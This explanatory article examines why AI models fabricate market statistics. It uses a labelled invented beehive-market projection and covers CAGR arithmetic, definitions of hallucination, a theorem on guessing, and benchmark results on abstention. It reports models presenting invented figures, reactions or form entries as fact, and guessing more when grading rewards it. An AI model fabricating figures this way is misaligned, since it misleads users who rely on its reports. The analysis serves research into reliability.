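# Fabricated statistics in AI-written market analysis without source data

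## What a market figure claims, and when it is fabricated

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People ask them to write market analyses, which report how much customers spend on a product, how fast that spending is growing and how much it will be in five or ten years. A human analyst would start from sales records, surveys or other firms' estimates. A language model can write the same kind of report from the request alone, and the result may contain exact market sizes, growth rates and forecast dates that did not come from any dataset, publication or calculation. Researchers usually call such output *hallucination*, a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

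The following projection is invented: the market for sensor-equipped beehives "was worth $4.2 billion in 2025 and will reach $10.7 billion by 2032, growing 14.3% a year". No firm published it and it is based on no data, but it reads like the projections that market research firms publish.

### The claims inside the sentence

The sentence is a *market projection*, a claim that a defined market had one size in a base year and will have another in a later year. Its market definition is loose. A sensor-equipped beehive could be a complete hive with built-in electronics, a thermometer clipped onto an ordinary wooden box, or either of these plus a subscription to the app that displays the readings. The sentence gives no region, so most readers will assume it covers the whole world. "Worth" probably means one year's sales revenue, the definition of market size in the *Technology and Innovation Report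 2025* from UNCTAD, the United Nations' trade and development body. It could also mean what buyers might spend if every likely customer bought. The dollars are presumably US dollars, and nothing indicates whether the 2032 figure includes inflation.

Then come the numbers: a starting value of $4.2 billion in the base year, 2025, a final value of $10.7 billion in 2032, and a growth rate. The rate is a *compound annual growth rate*, or CAGR, the constant yearly growth rate that would turn the starting value into the final value:

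CAGR = (final value ÷ starting value)^(1/number of years) − 1

The period from 2025 to 2032 is seven years. Dividing 10.7 by 4.2 gives 2.548, and the seventh root of 2.548 is 1.143. Subtracting 1 gives an annual growth rate of 14.3%. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis uses a variant of the same formula to calculate average annual growth in gross domestic product.

Once the dates are fixed, any two of the three numbers determine the third, so their agreement shows only that the arithmetic is correct. According to the World Bank's *Methodologies*, a growth rate of this kind does not reflect the values between the first and last. Beehive sales could stay flat until 2031 and then jump, and the CAGR would still be 14.3%.

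### How analysts arrive at a market size

Human analysts estimate the size of a market in two ways. Bottom-up sizing adds up the sales of individual companies or products. Top-down sizing starts with a larger total, such as all spending on beekeeping, and takes a share of it. *How to Determine Market Size*, a guide from the market research firm Freedonia Group, recommends doing both, because a gap between the results shows where the analyst needs to look further.

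Top-down and bottom-up estimates of the same market can differ very widely. Stanford University's *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Market Sizing Example* (2022) follows a team that sized the US market for treating chronic dry mouth. For the top-down estimate, the team multiplied the population of each age group by its rate of dry mouth, kept the 33% of cases that are moderate to severe and the 39% of sufferers who seek treatment, and assumed that each patient spends $500 a year. That gave $2.1 billion. For the bottom-up estimate, the team multiplied the yearly cost of each existing treatment by its number of users, which gave about $130 million for saliva substitutes, gums and pastes, and $77 million for two drugs, or $206 million in all.

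The totals differ by a factor of ten, partly because one is what a better treatment might earn and the other is what current treatments do earn. Neither is fabricated, because every input has a source or is stated as an assumption. The team also flagged the weak inputs. For instance, the 39% came from a study of patients with an average age of 64, and the team doubted that it held for younger people.

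Commercial firms' free summaries explain far less about how they reached their figures, and their figures also disagree. Global Info Research's *Global Beekeeping Equipment Market 2025* (2025) values all beekeeping equipment at $2.17 billion in 2024, while Market Research Future's *Beekeeping Equipment Market* gives $1.83 billion for a market of the same name in the same year. Figures for narrower markets depend on how each firm defines the market. Global Info Research's *Global Hive Monitoring Service Market 2025* (2025) values hive monitoring services at $137 million in 2024, with 4.4% yearly growth, and *Global Hive Monitoring Service Market Growth (Status and Outlook) 2025-2031* gives $136 million for 2025. The *Global Smart Beehive Monitoring Market Research Report 2025(Status and Outlook)* (2025) values "smart beehive monitoring" at $155.78 million in 2024, but with growth of 12.3%.

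A published market figure has a source, but that source may be poor. MarketPublishers' *Global Solar Powered Smart Beehive Market Research Report 2026(Status and Outlook)* (2026) values the market at $561 million in 2025. Its tables count hives in thousands of tonnes and price them by the kilogram, which suggests a template made for a bulk commodity.

The invented sentence is partly plausible when compared with these estimates. Its $4.2 billion for sensor hives alone is nearly double the higher estimate for all beekeeping equipment a year earlier. But its 14.3% growth rate is close to the 14.1% a year that Lucintel's *Smart Beehive Market Trends and Forecast* gives for 2025 to 2031, so a reader who checked only the growth rate would be reassured.

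### How a language model writes a number

A language model writes by next-word prediction. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numerical settings, until the model predicts well how existing passages continue. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next fragment, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, A. Shao (2025) argues that hallucinations will persist as long as models generate text this way, because they continue statistical patterns without any awareness of accuracy or intent to deceive.

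A language model generates numbers the same way it generates words. After "the market for sensor-equipped beehives was worth $", the most likely continuation is a digit, even if the training text never gave a figure for that market. The free abstract of Global Info Research's *Global Smart Beehive Monitoring Market 2024* (2024), a $3,480 report, illustrates the problem because it leaves its figures blank: the market was "valued at USD million in 2023" and will grow "with a CAGR of % during review period". A reader can tell what kind of number belongs in each blank but can't work out the correct value from the text.

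A model's *parametric memory* is what it can reproduce from its training without consulting a document. This memory contains no files that anyone could open. The model usually reproduces a fact accurately if thousands of training documents repeat it, but it may alter or fail to recall a figure that appeared only once, in one vendor's abstract. It also generally has no reliable record of where such a figure came from. *Closed-book generation* is writing from parametric memory alone.

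The alternative is *retrieval*, in which the system fetches documents, for example by web search, and adds them to the model's input, where they influence the prediction of the next words. Errors can still occur in finding, reading, combining and citing the documents. A model can also *abstain* by declining to answer or saying that the answer is unknown. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests, that abstention prevents invented content but adds no knowledge. "I have no data on this market" is less useful than a sourced estimate but better than an invented figure of $4.2 billion, although models often guess instead.

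Training that teaches a model to write fluent financial prose can also make it invent figures, even when the training includes calculation exercises. Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, use the term "numerical discipline" for a model's tendency to avoid absolute quantities when its input contains none. They asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, to summarize financial texts. When the texts contained no absolute numbers, the original model made up currency amounts in 0.8% of its summaries. They then fine-tuned (further trained) one version on about 1,000 examples of professional financial writing and another on about 3,500 examples that included calculation exercises. These versions made up currency amounts in 90 to 100% of their summaries of such texts. The experiment tested only summaries by one small model, so the rates are weak evidence of how a leading chatbot handles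 a market analysis.

### Four origins of a number

A model may recall a number from its training text. It may calculate one from stated assumptions, as when it writes that 100 million hives, 1% of them with sensors at $200 each, would make a market of $200 million. It may copy one from a document that the user supplied or that retrieval fetched. Or it may invent one, filling the place where a number belongs with digits it did not recall, calculate or copy.

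Recalling, calculating and copying can all produce a false statement. *New sources of inaccuracy?* opens with an example of copying. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, a feature that summarises search results, cited an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The system had copied the claim from a real page rather than making it up.

*HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace false statements from 14 language models to their origins by searching large public collections of training text for the matching facts. In type A errors, the correct fact was in the training text and the model still got it wrong, as often happened with statements about where US senators had studied. In type B errors, the training text contained the mistake, or contained the fact in another context, as was often the case for software packages that do not exist.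 In type C errors, the training text contained neither a correct nor an incorrect version, and the paper classes these as fabrication. The models are now old, and the tasks did not include market figures. Still, the method shows that firmly establishing a statement's origin requires the training text, and developers disclose little about theirs.

A figure can also be partly invented and partly calculated. Suppose a model invents the $4.2 billion and the 14.3% and then correctly calculates that seven years of such growth lead to $10.7 billion. Because the calculation used only invented inputs and the reader saw no assumptions, the $10.7 billion deserves no more trust than the inputs.

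### Unsourced, false and fabricated

A figure's *provenance* is the recorded path from the number in a text back to the data or document it came from. An *unsourced figure* is given without provenance the reader can check, though it may still be true. A false figure contradicts the facts. A *fabricated figure* is presented as fact, or as someone's forecast, although no source, dataset or actual calculation produced it.

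The beehive sentence cites no source, but that alone doesn't show it was fabricated. A writer could have taken an identical sentence from a paid report and failed to cite it. Readers know this one was invented only because they were told so, and real model output comes with no such notice.

Suppose a careful census of beekeepers later found sales of exactly $4.2 billion in 2025. The figure would be true but still fabricated, because the census played no part in producing it. Bang and colleagues likewise hold that a true answer can be a hallucination. In one of their examples, a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the document says they took place, and the model answers Paris. Paris is correct, but the answer counts as a hallucination because it departs from the text the model was supposed to follow.

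A model that repeats an outdated number from its training data has not fabricated it. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo when asked about the latest Summer Olympics. That answer was wrong by late 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it matched the training data. Similarly, a model that repeats a real 2024 estimate of the smart beehive market, with its date, has given a stale figure. If it presents the same number as a 2025 estimate to make the analysis look current, it attaches the number to a year for which nobody estimated it.

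Misremembered figures are harder to classify. A model might turn a real $2.4 billion into $4.2 billion, or give the size of the drone market as the size of the beehive market. Such figures come partly from memory, but they are fabricated under the definition because no source gave that value for that market. A reader who sees only the figure can't distinguish it from one with no basis at all.

If a model writes that it has no sales data, lists its guesses for hives, adoption and price, and multiplies them, the result may be badly wrong without being fabricated, because the reader can see that it is built from guesses. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) similarly argues that evaluations should treat "X is true" and "X is likely true" as different claims. The word "estimated" is not enough of a label by itself, because market research firms routinely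 write that a market "was estimated at" some value, and readers take this to mean that somebody did the estimating.

A real number may also come with a fabricated citation. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) classes invented or misassigned authors and identifiers as a separate category, referential errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), scholars examined the output of a question-answering system that often attached wrong journal names, authors or page numbers to otherwise valid references. The scholars rarely noticed these errors, though one scholar caught an error because the garbled name was their own. Conversely, a model may cite a real source for a number that the source does not contain. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (2025) gives the example of a model that puts Philippine economic growth in 2024 at 6% when the World Bank's figure was 5.7%.

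The $10.7 billion figure is a forecast of sales in 2032, so in 2026 it cannot yet be true or false. Liu and colleagues propose that a model hallucinates when at least one claim in its output is false according to a specified reference, which may be a document, a database or the state of the world. They classify each claim as true, false or unknown, and do not count unknown claims as hallucinations. In their example, a model gives the fictional country of Freedonia a population of two million, and they mark this made-up statistic as unknown. A forecast for 2032 would also be unknown, so a test based on this definition could pass it.

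Anyone can ask today whether somebody made a forecast, and on what basis. UNCTAD projects that the market for 17 frontier technologies, from artificial intelligence to gene editing, will grow from $2.5 trillion in 2023 to $16.4 trillion in 2033. According to its annex, staff took market sizes from vendors' reports with differing base years and extended each one to 2033 at the vendor's growth rate. The vendor's report on the internet of things forecasts only to 2027, according to its title, so UNCTAD's figure of $3.1 trillion for 2033 applies the vendor's growth rate for six years beyond that forecast. UNCTAD also warns that overlaps between technologies may lead to double counting. A reader may well reject the projection, but it is not fabricated, because an identifiable body made it by a method that others can repeat. The beehive forecast has no forecaster or method behind it, so it is fabricated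 even if sales in 2032 come to exactly $10.7 billion.

### What researchers count as hallucination

Most research on the problem uses the word "hallucination", but its meaning varies from study to study. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions and found no consistent usage. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites an audit of 103 publications and a survey of 171 practitioners that likewise found the definition inconsistent.

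The older standard definition of hallucination, from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), is content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". This suits translation and summarising, but a closed-book market analysis has no provided source. Bang and colleagues adapt the definition by using the training data in place of the missing source. They call a conflict with the input intrinsic hallucination and a conflict with the training data extrinsic hallucination, and they treat both as separate from factual accuracy. An invented figure for the beehive market would be extrinsic. But if a single web page in the training data had given the $4.2 billion figure, repeating it would not be hallucination by their definition, even if the page was wrong. *HAD* (2025) instead checks statements against real-world knowledge, and separates those that contradict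 established knowledge from fabrications that nobody can verify. Most invented market sizes would be fabrications in this sense, since there is rarely an established value for them to contradict.

*New sources of inaccuracy?* treats hallucination more broadly, as a form of misinformation produced without intent to deceive, and divides the subject into supply and demand. Supply covers how false output arises, from gaps in the training data, opaque training and weak checks before publication. Demand covers why people believe it. The commentary suggests fluency and an authoritative tone as likely reasons but acknowledges that their effect still needs testing. A growth rate with a decimal place would be an obvious example to test.

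Shao, Lu and Yang (2025) state in *Benford's Curse* that "numerical hallucination" has no universally accepted definition. They use the term to cover miscounting, copying a number wrongly, substituting one number for another and making values up. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* puts made-up statistics and measurements in their own category. Li and Liu sort invented numbers by how easily a checker can spot them. In the beehive sentence, "$4.2 billion" would be overt, because a simple search for currency amounts finds it, and "14.3% a year" would be harder, because a checker must compare it with the input. A phrase such as "a steadily growing market" would be the hardest to spot, because it is a claim about quantity with no digits in it.

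The meaning of a low error rate depends on how a test classifies errors and what it asks. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), a test of everyday calculations, counts arithmetic slips separately from hallucinations and reports almost no hallucinations (at most 1%). The paper attributes this to each problem having a single verifiable answer, which left little room for invention. A request for the size of the sensor-beehive market leaves much more room, because the market has no settled boundary and the firms that sell estimates of it disagree.

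## Why models guess at facts they have not learned

Chatbots often supply a figure for the sensor-beehive market when they have none, instead of stating that they don't have one. They treat other missing facts the same way. For *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". PGGB stands for the Production Guild of Great Britain.

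The paper appeared in *Nature* after the same four researchers released a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They trace guessing to two stages of a model's development. First, learning to predict the next word produces errors on certain kinds of fact, even if the training text has no mistakes. Later training could remove many of these errors, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models score a guess higher than an admission of ignorance. Three of the four authors work or have worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, so they have some interest in partly blaming the tests, although anyone can check their mathematics.

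### From writing text to judging it

False statements in the training text are an obvious cause of false output, so Kalai and colleagues exclude them by assuming error-free training text. A perfect predictor trained on unlimited text of this kind would write no falsehoods, and neither would an untrained program that completes everything with "I don't know". Their proof covers models that learn from a large but finite sample, as real models do.

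The proof links writing valid text to judging whether a text is valid. It divides all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones, which includes admissions of ignorance, and a set E of errors. The judging task is to label a mix of texts as "valid" or "error". Half are valid texts from the source of the training text, and half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can do this labeling because it assigns a probability to every text. Texts with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E, get the label "valid", and the rest get the label "error".

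A model that does badly on the quiz must also write errors. Suppose it writes an erroneous text with a probability above 1/|E|, so that the text gets the wrong label in the quiz. Errors fill half of the quiz and are all equally likely, so this text makes up only 1/(2|E|) of it. Each such text therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate in writing as to its error rate in the quiz.

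The model can also fail by giving valid texts too little probability. This part of the argument needs the model to be *calibrated*, which here means that it puts about as much total probability on texts below the cutoff as their source does. Valid texts below the cutoff can take up only a little of that total, at most 1/|E| each. The model must be spending the rest on errors. Adding the two cases together gives

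error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where the misclassification rate is the share of quiz items with the wrong label and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the cutoff. When the model answers questions, |V| becomes the largest number of valid answers to any question, and |E| the smallest number of wrong ones.

A single birthday illustrates the inequality. Suppose the source always gives a woman's date of birth, but the training sample leaves her out, and the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so every date gets the label "error". This label is correct for the 364 wrong dates but not for the true one, which makes up half the quiz, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. Two answers are valid, the true date and "I don't know", and δ is zero, so the bound is 1 − 2/364, or 99.5%. The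 model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

Calibration is a weaker assumption than accuracy. A forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, even though the forecasts don't distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Next-word training also pushes δ towards zero, because it minimises a penalty that falls as the model gives more probability to the text it sees. If the model put too much or too little total probability above the cutoff, multiplying all the probabilities above the cutoff by one constant and rescaling the rest would be an easy way to lower the penalty further.

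The inequality also helps explain why models rarely misspell words but often get obscure dates wrong. Spelling follows patterns that a classifier can learn from examples, so the misclassification rate is low, and so is the lower bound on the model's errors. The bound is higher for birthdays because no pattern links them to people's names.

### Facts that appear only once

The number of errors to expect on facts without a pattern depends on how many of those facts the training sample has missed. A method that goes back to Alan Turing makes it possible to estimate this number without seeing the missing facts. The share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once is a good estimate of the probability that the next observation will be new. For example, if 200 of 1,000 statements about birthdays each concern a person whom no other statement mentions, then about 20% of further statements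 will concern people absent from the sample.

Kalai and colleagues combine this estimate with their inequality to show that, for facts without a pattern, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is at least about the fraction of training facts that appear exactly once. In their example, if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, the model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. Country capitals appear many times, so the bound for them is near zero, and models seldom get them wrong.

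The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, holds even if a model perfectly memorises every fact it has seen once. The errors occur on facts missing from the training sample, and the number of once-seen facts only indicates how many are missing. Because the model's output can't depend on answers it never saw, the proof treats the missing birthdays as if someone drew them at random after training.

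The supplement also describes a calibrated learner whose error rate comes close to the bound. It memorises every answer in its training data. For any other question, it replies "I don't know" as often as that reply appears in the source for that question, and otherwise picks an answer at random. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a calibrated model abstains only at the rate found in its source and still guesses the rest of the time.

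The full bound has correction terms. With s for the share of once-seen facts and N for the number of training examples, it holds with at least 99% probability that

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N is about 12 points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. If s is 20% and δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and 19% with a billion. The rule of "at least 20%" is a good approximation only for very large samples.

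An earlier theorem by Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, linked hallucination to calibration but did not cover questions or the option of abstaining. Kalai and colleagues say later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts seen only once.

This explanation accounts less well for invented book and article references. Authors publicise their work, so most references appear several times in web pages, CVs and other papers' bibliographies. The bound for them should be low, yet models have often made references up. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself causes these errors, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. A model might get a market size wrong for the same reason, even if the figure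 appears in five press releases.

### Applying the bound to market sizes

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model's training text contains 1,000 statements of market size, and 400 of them each concern a market that no other statement covers. By Turing's estimate, about 40% of further statements would concern markets missing from the text. The size of the smartphone market would appear many times, as a country's capital does, while the market for solar-powered smart beehives might appear in one vendor's abstract or not at all. People who ask for a market analysis may well ask about obscure markets more often than the training text covers them, and the share of questions without a learned answer would then be higher.

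There are also many possible wrong answers. A dollar figure with two significant digits can take 270 values between $10 million and $9.9 billion, compared with 364 wrong dates for a birthday.

Market sizes fit the theorem badly in other ways. The result on once-seen facts assumes that each question has one correct answer, but the two firms that valued beekeeping equipment in 2024 gave different figures. The more general inequality can allow for this disagreement. If both firms' values and "I don't know" count as valid and the other 268 values are errors, the correction |V|/|E| is only about 1%. Deciding which values should count as valid is much harder when the market has no settled boundary.

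Market sizes are also less arbitrary than birthdays. Spending on sensor-equipped hives can't exceed spending on all hives, and a model may have learned roughly how many hives there are and what a sensor costs. It can use such facts to narrow the range, but the result would be an estimate, and the model would have to present it as one.

The theorem fits forecasts worst, because a statement about sales in 2032 is neither a valid text nor an error. It does apply to a statement such as "Lucintel forecasts growth of 14.1% a year", because that is a fixed fact about a publication, which a model can get wrong in the same way it can get a person's birthday wrong.

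The bound applies only to calibrated models, which in practice means models that have had only next-word training. Chatbots are trained further, and developers can use that training to break the calibration on purpose. A model that replaced all its guesses with "I don't know" would no longer match its source. Its δ would be large, and the inequality would then permit an error rate of zero. Kalai and colleagues agree that a model ought to be poorly calibrated in this sense after later training. The theorem explains where the tendency to guess comes from, but not why it persists in finished products.

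### Why right-or-wrong grading favours a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because developers select them by their test scores. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being correct therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even if it is a made-up market size with a 2% chance of matching the answer key.

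Developers use these scores when they choose training data, methods and model designs. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gives very little. Of the ten, WildBench also tests the tasks most like writing a market analysis, because it grades responses to real users' chats. On its ten-point scale, a response that does not meaningfully help the user scores 3 or 4, while a "fair" response that may contain factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. A grader following this scale could score a report with an invented market size above one that left the size blank.

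The team tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer 63.2%. A leaderboard based on accuracy would rank o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors. In the talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala argues that later training which treats "I don't know" as no better than an error also destroys the calibration a model had after next-word training.

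The usual remedy in human exams is to deduct points for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and an error −L. A guess with probability p of being correct then earns, on average,

p − L(1 − p)

This is above zero when p(1 + L) is greater than L, so guessing pays only if p exceeds the threshold

t = L/(1 + L)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L = 3, the threshold for answering is a 75% chance of being right. A model that is 80% likely to be right would score 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so it should answer. At 60%, it would average 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. Awarding t points for an abstention, where t is the threshold as a fraction, and none for an error creates the same incentive.

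By the same formula, a guess with probability p of being right is worth making only if L is below p/(1 − p). For the market size, where the guess has a 2% chance of being right, that limit is 1/49, so a wrong figure must do less than 1/49 as much harm as a right one does good. Few people deciding whether to invest in beehive sensors would consider a wrong figure that harmless.

If a test doesn't state its penalty for errors, a model can't adjust its answers to the stakes. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose *open rubrics*, which state the scoring in the question. They acknowledge that this makes tests less like ordinary use, where people rarely specify how sure they want the model to be. Someone who asks for a market analysis, for example, doesn't usually say how serious a wrong growth rate would be.

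### Four models and a simple check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of the time on SimpleQA to see how scoring affects the appeal of a method that reduces hallucination. They also tried each model with a simple check, in which the model answered twice, compared the answers and abstained if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in this table are calculated from the scores in the paper.

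| Model | Right | Right, with check | Wrong | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 for each error, the check raised all four models' scores, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

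When the questions stated the scoring, the check improved the scores at every penalty above zero. Abstaining has no benefit when errors carry no penalty, so at zero the team used a different check that picked the better of the two answers, and the scores rose by only one or two percentage points.

At the higher penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, even though the questions spelled out the scoring. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 75% likely to be correct, and a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were correct. In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough.

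The results for GPT-5-mini suggest that a model has a usable signal of which facts it has learned. When the question stated that only correct answers earn credit, the model's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its errors by 55.9 points. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was correct, so the model had mostly been right to abstain, yet a one-sentence instruction was enough to make it guess. The check on the four larger models also identified weak answers fairly well, since roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the answers it withheld were wrong.

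These measurements of output are evidence that models have some way to distinguish learned facts from missing ones, and that at least some of the guessing comes from how they use that distinction. They do not show what happens inside the network when a prompt contains an unfamiliar name.

None of this directly tests whether grading causes guessing. The team did not train one copy of a model under right-or-wrong scoring and another under penalties, which would have been the obvious comparison. Their experiment, which they describe as stylised, shows that accuracy scores would discourage a developer from adopting one particular remedy. Grading is probably not the only cause. Imitation of financial prose seems a more direct explanation than grading for the currency amounts that Li and Liu's fine-tuned models invented.

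### How often current models guess

The four models in the SimpleQA experiment are no longer the best available. The most useful test for newer models is AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, designed it to penalise wrong guesses. The current version has 3,000 private questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Models can't use web search or any other tool, so they must rely on what they learned in training. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities.

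Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a "hallucination rate" as follows:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

Of the questions that the model did not answer correctly, the rate is the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining or answering in part. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model does before it answers.

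| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | max | 59% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | max | 55% | November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | 50% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | 11% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | 4% | October 2026 |

Claude Fable 5.2, the most accurate model on the firm's leaderboard, answers 79% of the questions correctly at max effort and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is roughly 57% of those it does not get right.

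Whether 12% or 57% matters more depends on the question. Fable 5.2 will mostly answer correctly about well-documented facts. But a question about the size of an obscure market is likely to be among the 21% that the model can't answer correctly, and it guesses on more than half of those. These rates are only a rough guide to market analysis, because AA-Omniscience poses short questions that a model can decline in one sentence. A market analysis needs figures throughout, and a model that rarely guesses on short questions may behave differently when it has a whole report to fill.

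Hallucination rates from different tests are not interchangeable. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and, a few hours later, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model on its own test.

The spread from 4% to 59% is strong evidence that a finished model does not have to guess at most of the facts it lacks. Google's models have also changed quickly. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Only four of the 40 models tested then had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since replaced some of the questions, so the old and new rates are not strictly comparable, but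 this change alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 88% to 4%. A low rate also does not require a very large or knowledgeable model. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

A low hallucination rate doesn't prove good judgement, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Argon answers 48% of the questions correctly, while the published scores for Claude Opus 5.5 imply about 65%. Argon may have learned fewer of the facts, or it may decline some questions it would have answered correctly, and the scores don't show which. Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy is ten points higher than Argon's, but its hallucination rate is 11%, compared with Argon's 4%. At medium effort Carbon's rate is only 4%, so extra reasoning seems to make this model more likely to answer when it shouldn't.

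These results are compatible with the theorem, because all of these models have been through later training. They also partly test the argument about grading. Artificial Analysis (2026) now includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for a low hallucination rate. Within that component, a model that answers half the questions correctly and never guesses would gain from guessing only if more than about half of its guesses were right. But the component makes up only 15% of the index. In November 2026 the two highest-ranked models were Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which both guess on more than half of the questions they can't answer correctly. This fits Kalai and colleagues' expectation that other scores can easily outweigh a separate hallucination measure. Carbon ranked first in October with a hallucination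 rate of 11%, so a developer can still reach the top of such a ranking with a model that usually abstains.

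## How the request and the training text shape the number

The request "write a market analysis of sensor-equipped beehives" implies that the market's size is known and only needs to be written up. If the user also wants a table of sales by region and year, every cell needs a number.

### A sentence with blanks to fill

In most published market summaries, a named market "was valued at" one dollar amount in one year and "will reach" another by a later year, at a CAGR of some percentage. The Global Info Research abstract with blank figures follows the same sentence pattern.

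A model that has begun a sentence projecting a market's size will probably supply a number, because in the training text a number almost always comes next. The training text also determines what kind of number fits: an amount in millions or billions, a year in the near future, or a growth rate with one decimal place. This would explain why an invented projection looks complete, but it is only a hypothesis, based on how next-word prediction works and on experiments with other kinds of text.

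One of these experiments varied only the format of the answer. In *PhantomFill*, Usman (2026) showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but without the replies themselves. The models were then asked how people had reacted, so any description of the reactions would have to be invented. Each model answered once in two to four sentences of prose, once in a form whose fields all accepted "insufficient evidence" or a blank, and once in a form with required fields and no such option. The table shows how often the answers contained invented reactions.

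| Model | Prose | Form with a way out | Form with required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Nine smaller open models | 65–100% | 60–100% | 100% |

When GPT-5.5 answered in prose, it almost always wrote that it had no replies to describe, so a failure to detect the missing data can't explain why it filled in every required form. Haiku scored 0% on the required form because it refused to complete it, and Opus usually refused too. Sonnet invented reactions in nearly every answer, whatever the format, so the form is not the only cause.

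A second test used customer-support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 filled in the required field for the customer's mood in all 20 trials, with entries such as "frustrated". It never invented a quote for the required quotation field, and instead wrote that none was available. The mood field accepted only words from a fixed list, while the quotation field accepted any text, including a disclaimer.

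The slot between "USD" and "billion" in a market summary resembles the mood field, since only digits fit there. In prose, a model can still avoid the slot by writing a different sentence, so a request for a table or a spreadsheet probably produces more invented figures than a request for an essay. Usman's prose answers were too short to show whether a model would leave a gap in the middle of a ten-page report.

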